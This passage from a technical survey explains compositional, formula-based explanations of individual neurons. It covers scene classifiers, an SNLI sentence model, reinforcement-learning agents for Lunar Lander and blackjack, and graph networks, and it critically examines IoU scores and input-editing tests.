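The 69% is the share of neurons for which people could find a theme, so it doesn't measure how much of the neurons' behaviour the formulae explain. Mu and Andreas write that considerable behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest noisy activations, mistakes by the neurons and missing labels as possible reasons.

### Sentence pairs

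The same method works for text if we treat each text as a whole input, like the photographs in the toy example. Mu and Andreas chose *natural language inference*, the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar outdoors", the hypothesis "A person is making music" follows (entailment), "The man is asleep" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The man is famous" may or may not be true (neutral).

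Their model learned from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 labelled pairs. A recurrent network reads each sentence forwards and backwards and turns it into 512 numbers. The model combines the two sets of numbers with their differences and products, making 2,048 numbers, and passes them through two layers of 1,024 neurons. A final layer gives a score for each of the three answers. Mu and Andreas explain the 1,024 neurons right before the final layer, using 10,000 validation pairs as the probing dataset.

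Each of the 2,000 most common words has two attributes, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. So does each part of speech, such as noun or adjective. Four more attributes indicate whether the word overlap between the two sentences exceeds 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. This overlap is also an IoU, the number of distinct words the sentences share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. An additional operator, NEIGHBORS, replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning, joined by OR.

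The activation range differs from the one for photographs. These neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so the mask is every pair with an activation above zero. Mu and Andreas leave out neurons with fewer than 500 active pairs. The remaining masks each cover at least 5% of the data, which is at least ten times the share for photographs.

Many of the formulae describe shortcuts, crude rules that often give the right answer in SNLI but have little to do with what the sentences mean. The formula for neuron 870 is

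((premise has "man" AND hypothesis lacks "man") OR hypothesis has "eating") AND premise lacks "woman", OR hypothesis has "dancing"

with an IoU of 0.123. The neuron adds to the score for contradiction and subtracts from the score for entailment. One of its example pairs has a man working with flowers in the premise and women working with flowers in the hypothesis, which the model correctly calls a contradiction. But the formula is equally true if the premise is about a man and the hypothesis about a person, where there may be no conflict at all.

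Neuron 99 raises the entailment score. Its formula is mainly "word overlap above 75% AND no adjective in the hypothesis", with an IoU of 0.118. High overlap is a useful hint if hypotheses often repeat the premise with a few words left out. It fails for a pair such as "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog", which have the same words in a different order. The formula also includes premises with "basket" or "TV", which are probably chance matches among more than 4,000 attributes.

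These formulae are only partial descriptions. Mu and Andreas print two example pairs for each neuron, and for both neurons the pair with the higher activation does not satisfy the formula. For neuron 870, that pair's premise says "guy", but the formula requires "man". For neuron 99, the sentences are about a woman in a jacket riding a bike, and they share 6 of 11 distinct words (counting the full stop), an overlap of 55%. Gender and word overlap still seem to be the right general ideas.

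Because the neurons are next to the final layer, one can calculate their direct effect on the answer. Each activation is multiplied by a weight and added to the score for each class. In the flower example, neuron 870 has an activation of 27.64, with weights of 0.040 for contradiction and −0.046 for entailment. It therefore moves the two scores apart by

27.64 × (0.040 + 0.046) ≈ 2.4

The final layer turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, so setting this activation to zero would divide the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 11 (e^2.4). That is a large effect for one neuron, but the answer might not change, because the other 1,023 neurons also contribute.

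A high IoU in this task can mean very little. Neuron 473 scores 0.586, far above every photograph example, yet Mu and Andreas call it unclear. Its formula is true whenever the premise has a noun and the hypothesis lacks "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which must cover most pairs. If a neuron is active on 60% of pairs and an unrelated formula is true of 95%, the expected IoU is already 0.58, so neuron 473's score is no evidence that the three excluded words are informative. They may still be, because "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, and this neuron lowers the contradiction score.

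### Are well-explained neurons better neurons?

Mu and Andreas next asked whether neurons with higher IoU are also better for the task. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated the neuron. They then computed the correlation between this accuracy and IoU across neurons.

| | Scenes | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum formula length | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation of IoU with accuracy | 0.31 | −0.60 |
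| Effect of allowing longer formulae | stronger | weaker |

When well-explained neurons are active, the scene classifier is more accurate and the sentence model is less accurate. Mu and Andreas explain this difference by the kind of attributes used in the formulae. Scene labels name things that people consider relevant to recognising a scene, so a neuron that matches them is probably useful. The presence of single words is too simple a basis for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that is well described by a short formula over words is therefore probably a shortcut, and the model makes more mistakes when it relies on shortcuts.

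This account is plausible, and it gives a reason not to treat high IoU as a sign of quality in itself, but the correlations don't establish it. For scenes, a correlation of 0.31 means IoU accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons. Some scenes may also be easy. A bathroom has distinctive objects with clear labels, which could raise both the IoU of a bathroom neuron and the model's accuracy on bathrooms, without either causing the other.

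Mask size is a further complication for sentence pairs. Several of the highest-scoring formulae in the paper's appendix resemble the one for neuron 473: they require a noun in the premise and exclude a few words. A neuron can get a high IoU with such a formula because it is active on a large share of all pairs, and the model's accuracy on those pairs will then be close to its overall accuracy. If the model does better than average on the pairs that activate neurons that are rarely active, IoU and accuracy will be negatively correlated even without shortcuts. Comparing only neurons with masks of similar size would help to separate the effect of mask size from that of shortcuts.

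A whole network can also become more accurate while becoming less interpretable. Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, to AlexNet. The network's accuracy on scenes rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the labels fitted its neurons considerably less well.

### The copy-paste tests

A formula that describes a neuron correctly should help predict what the model will do with new inputs. Mu and Andreas tested this by editing inputs by hand. For a given type of scene, they read the three-attribute formulae of the neurons with the largest weights towards it. Most made sense. For example, water, foliage and rivers count towards "swimming hole". Others included unexpected attributes, such as the formula "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct" for one of the main "viaduct" neurons. This suggests that a washing machine in an image might make the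 network classify it as a viaduct.

They pasted laundry machines into a photograph of a forest path, and ResNet-18 did classify it as a viaduct. They then showed the same edited photographs to three other networks trained on Places365:

| Edit | Original answer (all four) | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the water blue | swimming hole | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
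| Paste laundry machines | forest path | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |
| Paste a cradle | street | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| Paste an igloo | corridor | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |

The blue-water edit was meant to move the answer away from "swimming hole", since neuron 483 responds to water that is not blue. The other three edits were each meant to produce a particular wrong answer. All four worked on ResNet-18, the network the formulae were derived from. On the other networks, they worked in 6 of 12 cases. Two of the failures, "laundromat" and "igloo", are reasonable answers because they describe what the edited picture contains.

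Mu and Andreas infer that an effect shared by several networks, such as the blue water effect, comes from a bias in the training photographs. The igloo effect occurred only in ResNet-18, so they consider it peculiar to that network. When they varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo still usually produced "clean room" unless it was too small. The cradle was less reliable.

Two similar tests on sentences each added a word from a neuron's formula to the hypothesis. One changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The other added "near a couch" to a sentence about women at a table, targeting a neuron for couch-related words. In both cases the correct answer changed from entailment to neutral, but the model switched to contradiction, as expected from the neurons' weights.

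The other two edits changed only the premise. In one, the hypothesis was that a blond woman is sitting down, and the original premise contradicted it by saying she was reaching into a golf hole. Without that detail the correct answer is neutral, but the model still answered contradiction. In the other, people sitting in a station became people sitting in a pool, so it no longer followed that they were inside, but the model still answered entailment. These unchanged answers fit with a shortcut based on the hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence than a new wrong answer, because a model's answer might stay the same after an edit for many reasons.

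The successful predictions count as some evidence, because each photograph has 365 possible answers and hardly anyone would have guessed "clean room" for an igloo in a corridor without reading the formula. But Mu and Andreas show only four edited photographs and four edited sentence pairs, chosen to illustrate the method, and give no success rate over many attempts. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper made this objection, calling the examples tantalising but noting the lack of large-scale measurements. It would also help to know how often an unrelated object of the same size changes the answer.

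The tests also don't isolate the neuron. Pasting an igloo into a photograph can change the activations of all 512 neurons in the layer, and any of them may be responsible for the new answer. In addition, the formulae cover only the top 0.5% of activations, but ResNet-18 averages each neuron's activations over the whole image before it computes the class scores, so lower activations count too. La Rosa and colleagues later explained these lower activations separately.

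A more direct test would make the same edit but hold the neuron at its original activations. If the network still answered "clean room", the neuron would not be necessary for the change. In this layer, one could also calculate the neuron's share of the effect by multiplying the change in its average activation by the difference between its weights for "clean room" and "corridor", then comparing the result with the total change in the difference between the two scores. Mu and Andreas give the weights but not the activations before and after the edits. A follow-up to *Network Dissection* by the same researchers, published in September 2020, investigated the causal role of single neurons.

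## A lunar lander and a blackjack player: formulae over game-state attributes

Formulae for a network that plays games can refer to the network's own inputs, as they did for the customer records. But many of those inputs are continuous numbers, such as speed or height, with no ready-made attributes. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided the range of each continuous input into intervals, using the trained network's estimate of how well it will do.

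### The games and the networks

In the first game, the player lands a small spacecraft on a pad. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists eight inputs: horizontal and vertical position and velocity, angle, angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. The player can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. The reward increases as the lander approaches the pad, slows down and levels out. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100.

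In blackjack, the inputs are the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11 without taking the total over 21. The player either takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick").

Jiang and colleagues trained a network for each game by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Each network has three layers of 64 neurons. For each action, the network estimates the total reward still to come. The player takes the action with the highest estimate, which is called the *value* of the state, V(s).

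They explain the neurons right before the output. The activation range is everything above zero, and the probing dataset for the lander has 10,000 game states. They leave out neurons that are active in fewer than 5% of the states.

### Where to divide a continuous number

Lu and colleagues cut salaries into equal steps in NeuroRule. Jiang and colleagues instead look for the threshold that best separates states of high value from states of low value. For a threshold τ on one input, they compute the *variance reduction*:

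VR(τ) = Var(V) − [w₁ · Var₁(V) + w₂ · Var₂(V)]

Here Var(V) is the variance of the value over all states, Var₁ and Var₂ are its variances among the states up to τ and above τ, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of states in the two groups.

Suppose four states have vertical velocities of −0.9, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.1 and values of 10, 12, 30 and 32. The variance of all four values is 101. A threshold of −0.5 leaves a variance of 1 in each half, so the reduction is 100. A threshold of −0.8 separates 10 from the other three values and reduces the variance by only about 40. The method therefore picks −0.5, then divides the resulting intervals in the same way.

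Adding intervals always describes the value more closely, so one needs a rule for when to stop. Jiang and colleagues replaced each state's value with the average of its interval and measured the mean squared error. The error fell quickly up to four intervals and slowly after that, so they used four for each of the six continuous inputs. Adding one attribute for each of the two legs gives 26, compared with 1,105 for the scene photographs.

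The thresholds for vertical velocity are −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07. These are scaled numbers, and Gymnasium gives a factor of 7.5 for converting them to the game's units of distance per second:

| Vertical velocity | In units per second | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.66 | falling faster than 5.0 | fast descent |
| −0.66 to −0.48 | falling at 3.6 to 5.0 | slow descent |
| −0.48 to 0.07 | between falling at 3.6 and rising at 0.5 | stable hovering |
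| above 0.07 | rising faster than 0.5 | ascent |

The names fit human intuition less well than Jiang and colleagues suggest. In Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an earlier version of the game, the lander starts 9.4 units above its landed height. At 3.5 units per second it would land in less than three seconds, yet this speed counts as stable hovering. The thresholds for angular velocity (0.00, 0.004 and 0.09) are even less intuitive. The second interval contains only landers turning by less than about 0.6 degrees per second, which a person would not treat as a separate category. It may partly pick out landers standing still on the ground.

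The method is also limited because it handles each input separately. A fast fall is harmless high up but dangerous near the ground, yet the velocity thresholds depend on the average over all heights.

The thresholds also follow changes in the value, and a given neuron's activation may change at different places. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) had already fitted thresholds to each neuron instead, in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They trained a decision tree to predict a neuron's activation from the state of a simulated robot. Each path through the tree is a set of threshold conditions joined by AND that leads to a range of activations. They then trained a classifier to predict the most likely path from an activation, so that one can read off a rule even when the robot's true state is unknown. However, because every neuron has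 its own thresholds, two neurons are harder to compare than with one shared list of attributes.

### Three neurons of the lander

Jiang and colleagues searched for formulae of up to five attributes with beam search and scored them by IoU. Neuron 19 has the simplest result:

left leg on the ground AND right leg on the ground

The IoU is 0.984, which chance does not plausibly explain. Two unrelated masks of equal size reach that score only if each covers more than 99% of the states, and the lander begins every game in the air. In the landed state that the paper shows, the activation is about 7.9.

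Neuron 41 has an even higher IoU of 0.999, but its formula is harder to interpret:

((angular velocity at or below 0 OR horizontal velocity from −0.34 to 0.48) AND right leg off the ground) OR horizontal velocity above 0.48 OR altitude above 1.37

The last attribute needs correcting. The paper's text gives it as altitude above 0.91, but the table lists thresholds of 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37, so the fourth and highest interval starts at 1.37. The lander starts at about 1.41 in Klimov's code, so if the table is right, this part of the formula applies to little more than the beginning of a game.

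Jiang and colleagues conclude that neuron 41 monitors a "high-energy" state, with either great height or high speed, but the formula doesn't support this. A lander hovering motionless just above the pad satisfies it, because its horizontal velocity is between −0.34 and 0.48 and its right leg is off the ground. A lander in flight satisfies the formula unless it is at once below a height of 1.37, moving left faster than 0.34 and turning in the positive direction, so "in flight" would be a better short description.

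Such a broad formula could score well without being informative, as with neuron 473 in the sentence model. If neuron 41 were active in 99.9% of states, a formula true of every state would score 0.999. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often neuron 41 is active, only that every neuron they analysed was active in at least 5% of states.

However, the result for neuron 19 makes it unlikely that neuron 41 is always active. Neuron 19 passed the 5% filter and matches its formula almost perfectly, so both legs must be on the ground in at least 4.9% of the states. In those states, neuron 41's formula is false unless the lander is sliding quickly to the right, which should be rare. Neuron 41 matches its formula with an IoU of 0.999, so it must also be inactive in nearly all of those states. It is therefore active in at most about 95% of all states, and a formula that is always true would score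 an IoU of at most about 0.95.

So the formula contains information, but perhaps not much more than "right leg off the ground". That attribute alone might score nearly as well, with the other four correcting a few states. The scores of shorter formulae would show whether this is true, as they did for some of the scene neurons, but Jiang and colleagues give only the final score.

Neuron 9 has an IoU of 0.840 with

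(left leg on the ground OR horizontal position below −0.02) AND altitude at most 1.37

The neuron is usually active when the lander is left of centre or has its left leg down. This is more accurate than their description of it as a monitor of the low-altitude left region. The position −0.02 is almost exactly at the centre of the pad, which extends from −0.2 to 0.2, and the altitude limit of 1.37 excludes only the top of the flight. The formula is also true when the lander is standing right of centre with its left leg on the ground.

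### Five neurons of the blackjack player

Blackjack needs no thresholds, because each total and each dealer's card can be an attribute. The table also shows the weights with which each neuron's activation counts towards the two actions:

| Neuron | Formula | IoU | Weight for stick | Weight for hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | total of 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 13 | total of 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.81 | −0.35 |
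| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 6 | total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 60 | (total of 20 AND no usable ace) OR (total of 21 AND dealer shows 10) | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.27 |

Neuron 28, the clearest example, is active on strong totals and raises the estimate for sticking more than the one for hitting. Neuron 13 lowers both estimates but lowers the one for sticking more, which shifts the choice towards hitting when the total is small.

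Neuron 28's IoU of 0.92 is better evidence for its formula than neuron 6's 0.89 is for its own. If all 13 ranks are equally likely, about 35% of two-card hands total 17 to 21, so an unrelated neuron that is active on 35% of hands would have an expected IoU of only 0.21 with neuron 28's formula. By contrast, about 88% of two-card hands total something other than 9, 10 or 11. An unrelated neuron that is active on 90% of hands would have an expected IoU of 0.80 with neuron 6's formula, and one that is always active would score 0.88. These figures ignore hands with three or more cards, but that should hardly matter given how large the difference is. Neuron 6's score can't be interpreted without knowing how often the neuron is active.

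Jiang and colleagues describe neuron 60 as lowering the estimates in "almost-lost situations". This is mistaken, because a player who sticks on 21 cannot lose, and one who sticks on 20 loses only if the dealer gets 21. The weights are negative, but they need another explanation.

### Moving the lander and changing the hand

To test the formulae, Jiang and colleagues changed an input so that a neuron's formula became false, then checked the neuron and the action. Neuron 5 has a large weight for firing the left engine, and the main attribute in its formula is a horizontal position above 0.23, which is just to the right of the pad. With the lander at 0.27, the neuron's value is 4.00 and the player fires the left engine to correct its course. When they moved the lander to −0.24 and left everything else the same, the value dropped to −4.48 and the player fired the main engine instead. (These values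 are weighted sums, so the second one means an activation of zero.)

This is better evidence than overlap counts, because only one input changed. It shows that neuron 5 depends on horizontal position as the formula predicts, at least for this pair of states. But as with the pasted igloo, other neurons may be responsible for the new action. For instance, the published formula for neuron 9 is false at 0.27 and true at −0.24, so the same move should have switched neuron 9 on.

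A single move can also fit several formulae. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues chose the intervals by hand and reported the same experiment, with the same two values, as support for a different formula for neuron 5:

(position outside −0.25 to 0 AND angle outside −1 to −0.15 AND (horizontal velocity from −0.4 to 0.2 OR position from 0.25 to 0.4)) OR angle from 0.15 to 1

The tested state had a horizontal velocity of −0.13 and an angle of 0.13, so the older formula is true at a position of 0.27 and false at −0.24, just like "position above 0.23". The two formulae disagree at positions such as 0.1 and −0.3, where only the older one is true. Moving the lander to one of those positions would have been a much more useful test.

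The blackjack tests have the same problem. Changing the player's total from 20 to 14 lowered neuron 28's activation from 2.04 to −1.03, and the player switched from stick to hit. But any competent player is much more willing to hit on 14 than on 20, whatever its neurons represent, so the switch is little evidence of what neuron 28 does.

One can estimate how much the neuron contributed. At a total of 20, it moves the estimate for sticking ahead of the estimate for hitting by

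2.04 × (0.37 − 0.16) ≈ 0.43

With one unit at stake and no usable ace, the true difference is at least twice as large. Hitting on 20 loses immediately unless the next card is an ace, so its expected result is about −0.85 at best, while sticking on 20 wins more often than it loses. If the network's estimates are roughly accurate, setting neuron 28 to zero would not be enough to make the player hit on 20, so other neurons must also have changed when the total became 14.

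### Wider networks and longer training

All these results come from a network with three layers of 64 neurons, which Jiang and colleagues chose partly because its neurons are easy to explain, as measured by their mean IoU. They trained lander networks of several sizes, and every one solved the task. The mean IoU fell steadily as the layers became wider and was highest with three layers.

They attribute this to wider networks spreading what they have learned over more neurons, so that each neuron matches a short formula less well. That is plausible, but the mean IoU could also fall because neurons in wider networks are active in fewer states, which makes a high score harder to reach. Either way, a network can play well without neurons that match simple formulae. Lu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by pruning their customer network down to three hidden neurons.

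Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect of training time in networks that classify graphs, in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. One of their networks predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. Its accuracy on new molecules was the same after 100 and 400 rounds of training, but its neurons generally became harder to explain the longer it trained.

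### Earlier formulae for graph networks

In a graph network, each neuron gives one activation per node, much as a convolutional neuron gives one per image position. Xuanyuan and colleagues wrote formulae over a node's *degree*, which is its number of links, and over the types and degrees of its neighbours. They set degree thresholds at regular steps, such as more than 1, more than 3 and so on up to 99. They scored each formula by multiplying IoU by the share of the neuron's total activation that fell inside the formula's mask. They also tried several activation thresholds and kept the one with the best score, so the activation range partly adapted to the formula.

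Many neurons reached a perfect score of 1 in a network that classifies graphs of film actors as action or romance. Neuron 21 is active on nodes with a degree of at most 7, and neuron 12 on nodes with a degree of at most 5. Their formulae are nearly the same, but neuron 21 is a strong sign of action and neuron 12 of romance, a difference one can discover only by looking at the outgoing weights.

The molecule network has at least three neurons that respond to nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms), which are a known cause of mutations. Because these neurons duplicate one another, removing one may barely change the output even if the network relies on nitro groups. Xuanyuan and colleagues therefore rejected ablation as a measure of importance.

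Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, explain groups of neurons instead. Their *activation rule* is a set of neurons that are active together on a node, mostly in graphs the network puts in one class. They then describe the nodes that satisfy the rule using numeric intervals for properties such as degree and number of triangles.

The test graphs are artificial and contain either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. One rule, which requires six neurons to be active together, holds for at least one node in 474 of the graphs that the network classified as houses and in only 16 of the others. The best description of these nodes is that they have a degree of 2, no link between their two neighbours, and exactly one triangle nearby that doesn't include the node. This description matches the bottom corners of the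 house.

Their score for descriptions, weighted relative accuracy, takes the base rate into account:

WRAcc = q · (r − p)

Here q is the share of nodes that fit the description, r is the share of those nodes that satisfy the rule, and p is the share of all nodes that satisfy the rule. The description of the house corners scores 0.24 out of a possible 0.25. A description that fits every node has r equal to p, so it scores 0. If almost all nodes satisfy the rule, the IoU of that description would still be close to 1.

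## Five activation ranges per neuron in a scene classifier

The scene, sentence and game neurons each had one formula, covering either the top 0.5% of activations or all activations above zero. La Rosa and colleagues used Mu and Andreas's scene classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and wrote five formulae for each neuron, one for each activation range from weakest to strongest.

They first checked whether the choice of range matters. For 100 neurons, they widened the range in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the range grew, more of the best formulae used colours and fewer used scenes. This is partly because a wider range favours attributes that cover more pixels. But when they took ranges of the same sizes from the bottom, starting just above zero, the mix of attributes was different, so the position of the range must matter too.

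### One formula for each range

La Rosa and colleagues set the ranges by using K-means to group a neuron's non-zero activations over the probing dataset. K-means starts with five centre values and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Because activations are single numbers, the groups are adjacent intervals. Range 1 holds the lowest non-zero activations and range 5 the highest.

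If a group runs from τ₁ to τ₂, and N(τ₁, τ₂) is the neuron's mask for that range, the explanation is

L*(τ₁, τ₂) = the formula L of up to three attributes that maximises IoU(N(τ₁, τ₂), L)

and the explanation of the neuron is the list of all five. The earlier methods are special cases. With a single range, from the threshold for the top 0.5% up to infinity, this is the search of Mu and Andreas. If formulae may also have only one attribute, it is Network Dissection.

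The probing dataset is again ADE20K. Five searches per neuron would have been very slow, so La Rosa and colleagues added a heuristic that skips most candidates and cuts a search from about an hour to under two minutes.

### Five measures besides IoU

Activation coverage (the share of the neuron's mask that the formula covers) and detection accuracy (the share of the formula's mask that lies in the range) both count pixels. La Rosa and colleagues add two measures that count whole images and one that runs the network again on altered images:

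| Measure | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation coverage | images with any overlap ÷ images with an activation in the range | When an image has activations in this range, do any of them fall where the formula is true? |
| Sample coverage | images with any overlap ÷ images where the formula is true somewhere | When the formula is true somewhere in an image, does any of that area have activations in this range? |
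| Label masking | similarity of activations before and after hiding everything outside the formula's mask | Does the pattern of activations survive when only the formula's pixels are visible? |

The two image measures are lenient because an image counts if even one pixel overlaps. The paper also misleadingly describes explanation coverage as how often the neuron is active in the range when the formula is true. The equation divides by the number of images with an activation in the range, so it measures how often the formula is true when the neuron is active in the range.

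Label masking uses cosine similarity to compare the old and new activations at the positions originally in the range. Cosine similarity is 1 whenever one pattern is a multiple of the other. If hiding the rest of the image halved every activation, the score would still be 1, even though the halved activations might fall in a different range.

Each measure is easy to satisfy by itself. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) repeated the search to maximize detection accuracy instead of IoU. Average detection accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.68, but activation coverage fell from 0.37 to 0.01. In range 1, the new formulae had a detection accuracy of 0.89 but covered almost none of the range. The search presumably found small attributes that the neuron barely responds to, so nearly all their pixels have weak activations.

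### The scores in each range

These are the averages for ResNet-18, with the two earlier methods for comparison:

| Range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Explanation coverage | Sample coverage | Label masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
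| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Top 0.5%, three attributes | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Top 0.5%, one attribute | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

IoU falls steadily from the weakest activations to the strongest. La Rosa and colleagues found the same decline in AlexNet, and also when they replaced ADE20K with Pascal, another labelled dataset. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* reports that the average IoU across all 512 neurons of the ResNet-18 layer falls from 0.219 in range 1 to 0.070 in range 5.

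IoU averages 0.15 over the five ranges, almost double the 0.08 for the top 0.5%. This is weak evidence for the new method. La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two lowest ranges raise the average, which is about 0.10 without them. Wider ranges also make higher scores possible, so even the remaining advantage may not come from better descriptions.

In range 5, sample coverage is 0.53 but detection accuracy is 0.18. In about half of the images where the formula is true somewhere, at least one of the strongest activations falls on the area where it is true, but these activations cover less than a fifth of that area overall. Scene labels probably widen the gap because they cover whole photographs.

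### Why the lowest range scores best

Range 1's explanations score best, but their formulae are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours with a common background, such as "black OR blue OR sky". The same few formulae recur across many neurons.

La Rosa and colleagues then ran the search on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and all five ranges received formulae of this kind. They therefore treat these formulae as default labels, which the search returns when there is no pattern to find. They call a range with such a formula *unspecialised*.

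The scores in the table fit this interpretation. If a formula is unrelated to a range, its expected activation coverage is the share of all pixels where the formula is true, and its expected detection accuracy is the share of all pixels that are in the range. Suppose a colour formula is true of 54% of all pixels and range 1 contains 34% of all pixels. Two unrelated masks of those sizes would have an activation coverage of 0.54, a detection accuracy of 0.34 and an IoU of about 0.26, which almost exactly match the top row of the table. La Rosa and colleagues don't report how large the ranges are, but neither size is implausible.

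The top 0.5% of activations is very different. This range holds 0.5% of the pixels by definition, so an unrelated formula would have a detection accuracy of about 0.005. Three-attribute formulae average 0.18, 36 times as high, even though their IoU is only 0.08.

The explanation coverage of 0.99 in range 1 is no more impressive than the IoU. If a formula is true of half of all pixels, and the range covers a large part of most images, the two will overlap somewhere in nearly every image. Label masking doesn't reveal the problem either. Range 1 scores 0.64 on it, higher than range 5, perhaps because a formula that covers half the image leaves the other half visible.

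Unspecialised ranges are not always the lowest ones. ResNet-18 passes each neuron's weighted sum through a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so its lowest non-zero activations are the ones closest to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet-161 without a ReLU, where activations can be negative and the values near zero end up in the middle. They looked at 128 random neurons and counted the unspecialised ranges:

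| Network | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The high scores shift in the same way. In DenseNet-161, the average IoU is 0.26 in ranges 2 and 3, but only 0.14 in range 1 and 0.11 in range 5. This is good evidence that generic formulae and high scores both occur with activations near zero, whichever range those fall in. Strongly negative activations, by contrast, usually get a specific formula. Whether the network uses these activations depends on the next step, because a ReLU there would set them all to zero.

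A few ranges have formulae that begin with default labels but end with something more specific. La Rosa and colleagues call these ranges *weakly specialised*. They make up at most 3% of the ranges at any of the five levels in ResNet-18 and up to 17% in DenseNet-161, and most are next to unspecialised ranges. They may arise because K-means put a boundary in the wrong place.

A default formula shows only that the search found no better match among the available labels, so the range may still have a pattern. The defaults also depend on those labels. When *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* replaced human annotations with regions marked by a segmentation model, the usual formula for range 1 changed from one with "building" to one with "person", although the neurons were the same. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest not searching for the best formula in ranges with default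 formulas, because many combinations score almost equally well.

### Streets, windmills and closets

Above the unspecialised ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found that weak activations match general attributes such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones match more specific objects. They call this pattern *progressive specialisation*.

Neuron 455 is their example. Its formulae describe streets, in more and more specific settings as the activation rises. Someone who saw only the formula for the strongest activations would think that the neuron responds to one narrow kind of street scene, and would be surprised to find it weakly active on other streets. (The "specialisation" that Mu and Andreas describe is different. They use the word for formulae such as "water AND NOT blue", which narrow an attribute within a single range.)

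The formulae for neuron 368 have no such common theme. Depending on the range, they include windmills, closets or amusement parks. These scenes may share a visual pattern that no label describes, as the cradles, buses and fire escapes share vertical rails, but finding it would require looking at the images. If there is no such pattern, the formula for one range doesn't help explain the others.

The final layer of ResNet-18 cannot treat these ranges separately because it uses only each neuron's average over the image. A weak activation over a large area can have the same effect as a strong one over a small area. Neuron 368 therefore raises and lowers the same class scores for a closet as for a windmill, and the network must use other neurons to distinguish the two.

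Part of progressive specialisation may also come from the way researchers enlarge the activation maps. La Rosa and colleagues observe that weak activations tend to surround the objects that strong activations fall on. Interpolation would produce this effect by itself. Suppose one position on the coarse grid has an activation of 10 and all its neighbours have 0. Bilinear interpolation turns this single value into a hill that slopes down on every side:

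| Activation after enlarging | Share of the hill's pixels |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 2% |
| 6 to 8 | 7% |
| 4 to 6 | 14% |
| 2 to 4 | 24% |
| 0 to 2 | 52% |

If the object at the centre is a lamp, many of the weaker pixels will be on the wall behind it. The lower ranges would then match "wall", even if the neuron responded only to lamps. This could explain many cases where the formulae change from a general background to a specific object from lower to higher ranges, though it would not easily explain neuron 455, whose formulae repeatedly include streets. Repeating the analysis on the original grid, without enlarging it, would show how many of these cases it explains.

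Some evidence that what a neuron responds to changes between ranges doesn't depend on interpolation, K-means or IoU. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. They averaged each neuron's activations over the whole image, divided the values from zero to the maximum into eight equal ranges, and plotted the classes of the images in each range. For neuron 136, the images with the highest activations show snowmobiles, skis and sleds, while those with lower activations show dogs and similar animals. For neuron 140, all the ranges contain birds, but of different kinds.

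The highest steps contain few images, so their exact proportions are uncertain. Dogs and snow may also be related, since some dogs pull sleds. Still, a description based only on the strongest activations of neuron 136 would leave out dogs.

### How many neurons are polysemantic

Mu and Andreas looked at each neuron's top 0.5% of activations and judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues looked at the formulae for all five ranges and judged about 85% to be polysemantic. They call the remaining 15% or so *highly specialised* because these neurons respond to related attributes in every range.

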